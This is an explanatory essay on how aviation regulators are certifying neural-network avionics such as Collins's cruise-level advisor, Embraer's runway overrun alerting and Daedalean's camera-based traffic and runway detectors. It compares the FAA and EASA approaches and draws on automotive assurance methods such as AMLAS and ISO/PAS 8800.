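The avionics company Collins Aerospace deliberately chose a modest function for its first project with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) software suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. If the network suggests an altitude 2,000 feet too low, the pilot can ignore the suggestion, and following it would burn extra fuel. The function therefore falls under level D.

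Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the white paper that opened the project. It covered the network's design, intended use and ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could satisfy its rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment. The network had to meet the full assurance requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program.

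None of this evidence explains what a weight does. Ford, who describes the Collins project in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, says the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice".

As Bezzecchi and colleagues say, the project demonstrates that authorities can certify machine learning under existing processes, but it was an easy case. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply, so the FAA never had to decide what could replace them. Collins also had the original algorithm, which could supply a reference answer for any test case. Nobody has such an algorithm for finding runways in photographs. And an issue paper is an agreement about what evidence to provide; it does not approve a product.

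In December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for artificial intelligence when it approved an Embraer aircraft system that uses neural networks. The system, called the Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway.

The underlying physics is simple. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and loses 2 metres per second of speed every second needs

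70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 m

to stop. On a wet runway, where it might lose only 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 1,633 m. A real system has to allow for much more, such as wind, weight and how far along the runway the aircraft will touch down, and it has to keep recalculating.

According to ANAC, Embraer used multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks, because they calculate quickly and need little memory. That suggests they replace a more demanding calculation, as in Collins's project, although ANAC doesn't describe what they compute. The weights are frozen. The system only gives warnings, which makes it Level 1 on EASA's scale of authority. ANAC's announcement omits the development assurance level and the evidence that Embraer supplied.

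EASA may have accepted the same networks. In July 2026 it followed ANAC in approving a ROAAS for Embraer's E2 airliners, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* had named this kind of system as a likely candidate for Europe's first AI certification. But ANAC's announcement didn't name the aircraft type. AIN mentions "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes an "energy-based system". Either description would fit a neural network or conventional code, so EASA has probably approved a network, but this isn't certain.

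Flying with the system will soon show how often it gives false alarms, but missed alarms will take much longer to measure. Suppose one landing in 100,000 needs a warning. A hundred aircraft that each land four times a day make 146,000 landings a year, so only one or two of those landings would need a warning. A year without a missed warning would provide very little evidence of how reliably the networks give one.

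### The traffic detectors

PilotEye uses a camera to find other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position. Daedalean, which worked with EASA on CoDANN, supplies the networks. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, the manufacturer Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to add equipment to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the system at the same time. Ailumina Vista is a version of PilotEye for helicopters.

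AIN (2025) reported that both versions are meant for level C. This is lower than the level B that CoDANN II's analysis pointed to for a similar detector. FAA guidance for the lightest aeroplanes sets lower levels than the guidance for airliners, which may explain the difference.

The expected certification date for Daedalean's PilotEye has slipped repeatedly. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) gave 2023, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025, and in June 2025 AIN reported the end of that year. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, written after August 2025, still describes the system as uncertified. The defence and aerospace company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International, and moved Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, to its military programmes.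 Destinus says the civil work will continue.

By mid-2025 the project had passed two of its four audits. In conventional software projects, the first two audits examine the plans and the development work, the third examines verification, and the fourth checks that everything is complete. If the regulators kept to that order, they had accepted Daedalean's plan for learning assurance and how it was carrying out that plan, but not yet the test results. The third audit, which AOPA expected to begin that summer, would cover the evidence on generalisation and robustness, where the approach faces its hardest objectives.

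Gouverneur described the evidence in Scerri's (2025) *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. Daedalean divided the world into regions and flew an aircraft and a helicopter over Europe and the United States to collect images of deserts, mountains and other surroundings. It trained the networks on one set of data, verified them on a separate set, and then locked them. These are the main steps of the W-shaped process. Gouverneur said that both regulators had now given the company guidance on certifying such systems.

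He told AOPA that a network has "too many parameters for a human to control and trace", so the plan evidently did not include explaining the weights. The regulators may still have asked for other explanations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA bases its special conditions on the objectives in its concept papers, which include development explainability.

Gouverneur also stressed that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. AOPA concludes that the system is "always predictable", but this doesn't follow. A deterministic network that misclassifies a certain cloud as a parachute will do so every time it receives the same image, but nobody can predict the error until someone has run that image through the network.

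The reason for the delays is unclear. The regulators may have found gaps in the evidence, which would mean the process was working as intended. They may have been learning the method alongside the applicant, or the company may have had other priorities. The audit findings would show which explanation is right, but they aren't public.

### The nearest thing to the runway detector

Daedalean has also built a system that finds runways. In a joint study published in 2022, Daedalean and the FAA used it to examine how neural networks could guide small aircraft to a landing. They wanted to see whether a camera could serve as a backup when satellite positioning fails, and whether EASA's W-shaped process could be a basis for FAA policy. The study was research and didn't lead to an approval.

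Daedalean once planned to certify its landing guidance at level C in 2023, as an aid to the pilot, and to upgrade it to level B in 2024 so that it could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. Neither happened on schedule, and EASA's 2024 guidance then ruled out level B for the time being.

The landing guidance has worked in demonstrations. Gouverneur described a 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight without satellite signals, during which the crew also used the traffic detector and finished with the optical landing guidance. One success is weak evidence, though. If such flights are independent trials, it shows with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than 95% of them.

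| Project | Function | Level | Source of the right answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RCL | Suggests a cruise altitude | D | The algorithm it replaces | FAA agreed the means of compliance |
| Embraer ROAAS | Warns of a runway overrun | Not announced | Probably a landing calculation | ANAC approved it; EASA approved a ROAAS for the E2 |
| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | Warn of other aircraft | C | Labelled images | Two of four audits passed by mid-2025; no certification announced |
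| Daedalean landing guidance | Finds the runway | C, then B, as planned | Labelled images | Research with the FAA; no certification announced |

The two projects that got furthest probably both had a calculation to check the network against, and the other two did not. Four projects are too few to prove that this explains their progress, and the two that got furthest also had simpler functions. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if the hardest part of learning assurance is using images in place of a written specification.

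These approvals and agreements show that authorities will accept a case without an explanation of the weights when the function is limited and a person makes the decisions. They don't yet show that learning assurance catches dangerous defects, because that would take a long service record or a comparison of networks developed with and without it, and neither exists.

### European standards and American projects

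Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA began with a roadmap in 2020 and wrote general objectives before approving anything. The FAA started a year or two later. It held technical meetings with companies in 2022 and 2023 and drew on those meetings for its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance. It prefers to work out the details on actual products.

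The FAA's roadmap contains seven principles and no detailed certification rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA wants to

- work within the existing aviation system, using new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short;
- insist on assurance that AI is safe, and preferably use AI to make flying safer;
- avoid treating AI as a person, so that designers and developers remain accountable;
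- separate "learned" systems, whose weights are frozen, from "learning" ones that change in service, and begin with the first kind;
- proceed in small steps, starting with functions such as level D advice;
- gain early experience where the risk is lower, for example on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights;
- rely on standards that industry and regulators write together.

The accountability principle comes closest to requiring an explanation. It will require applicants to show that the AI's decisions trace to requirements and that people can either understand or oversee them. Tracing a decision to a requirement is easier than tracing a weight to one. For the runway detector, an engineer could link the reported corners to an accuracy requirement and show that a pilot can reject them, without explaining how the network found them.

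In its meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements. For the runway detector, these would be roughly:

1. *Precision*: how closely the detected corners match the marked ones.
2. *Behaviour*: what the detector does inside the ODD, and what it does outside.
3. *Expected error*: how large its errors will be on new images.
4. *Level of confidence*: how sure the statistics allow anyone to be about its outputs.
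5. *Sensitivity*: how far the corners move when the image changes slightly.
6. *Data completeness*: whether the images cover the whole range of valid inputs.

An engineer can assess the first five by running the finished detector and the sixth by examining the data. In this list, the FAA therefore asks for less information about the development process than EASA does, and no more about the weights.

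EASA's general objectives give every applicant the same target, but the agency had to write many of them before anyone had tried to meet them on a certified product. The FAA's approach produces experience sooner, but that experience mostly stays between one company and its regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more of their issue papers and review items for common uses of AI, so that other companies know what to expect. They also warn that a manufacturer might have to certify the same network twice under different requirements, which could make certification uneconomic.

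In practice, the approaches overlap more than you would expect from their names. EASA has been handling individual projects under special conditions while it writes rules, and the FAA is helping to write the joint standard. Both agencies sent delegations to Daedalean for audits. American researchers are also still looking for methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates existing ways to verify such systems and acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

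### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or work with them, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, so it was not yet clear which requirements EASA would keep.

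A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. The maker of a runway detector should learn from it how the requirements fit into the rules for aircraft. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, a 2024 survey, gave the end of 2027 as the date for the whole rulemaking task.

The proposal is also how EASA is responding to the European Union's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that those who write aviation rules for safety-related AI have to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which don't apply directly to aircraft. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA hopes its specifications will first serve the areas of aviation that Article 108 identifies and later extend to others.

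The Act requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA similarly describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". A manufacturer could provide information on all four without explaining the weights, although such an explanation might help with some of them.

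Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, released on 3 June 2026, covers much more than the first proposal. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic), and it explores Level 3 systems, such as a detector that lands an aircraft with nobody on board. The 2024 survey had forecast guidance on Level 3 by the end of 2025. EASA calls the draft a "vector of exploration" and plans no further concept papers under the current roadmap. EASA is now prepared to discuss a wider range of systems, although there is very little service experience with the simpler ones.

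### The joint standard is still a draft

ED-324 / ARP6983, the standard that would give both authorities a common method, is also behind schedule. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

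Even after the standard is published, each authority has to recognise it before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, to address the whole development of a network, and to reflect a wide range of real projects. EASA also worried that it would arrive too late for the rulemaking under the AI Act, and the FAA still has reservations about its emphasis on process.

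EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting guidance on use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning even later, in June 2027. Until then, a company that wanted to train a landing system by trial and error would have EASA's draft concept paper but no industry standard.

### Safety cases for cars

Car makers face a similar problem, and their methods also rely mostly on data, testing and monitoring. The committee behind ED-324 drew on one of these methods, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021.

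AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. These stages are close to the W-shaped process, but they produce a structured argument. At each stage, developers add part of the argument by linking a claim, such as "the test data are sufficient", to the evidence for it, so a reviewer can challenge a particular link. Under EASA's approach, the reviewer mainly checks whether the manufacturer has met a list of objectives, and the argument that connects them is easier to miss.

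Swedish researchers and companies tested AMLAS on SMIRK, a simulated system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and published the software with a complete safety case. When SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, a YOLO network examines the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, trained to recognise familiar images, checks whether the image is too unusual to trust. SMIRK brakes only if the first network finds a pedestrian and the second accepts the image. If the second network rejects the image, the driver has to react.

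The requirements for the detector include finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may also miss a pedestrian in no more than one of the five. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would meet the first requirement but fail the second, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. It would miss two or more times in about 4% of sequences if its errors were independent, and in 7% if they always came together. The runway detector also needs a limit on runs of errors.

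SMIRK's safety case is useful because anyone can read it, unlike those of the aviation projects, but no authority had to approve it. It covers only a single pedestrian on or beside a straight rural road in good conditions. The developers also generated the training and test images with the same simulator that runs the system, so the data match the domain almost by construction. With a real camera, that match is the hardest premise to establish.

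In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It builds on two car standards, one for faults in electronics and software, and one for systems that cause harm while working as designed, such as a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in glare. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, verify it, write an assurance argument and monitor the system on the road. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Car makers can already use ISO/PAS 8800, but ED-324, which will cover neural networks in aircraft, is not yet available.
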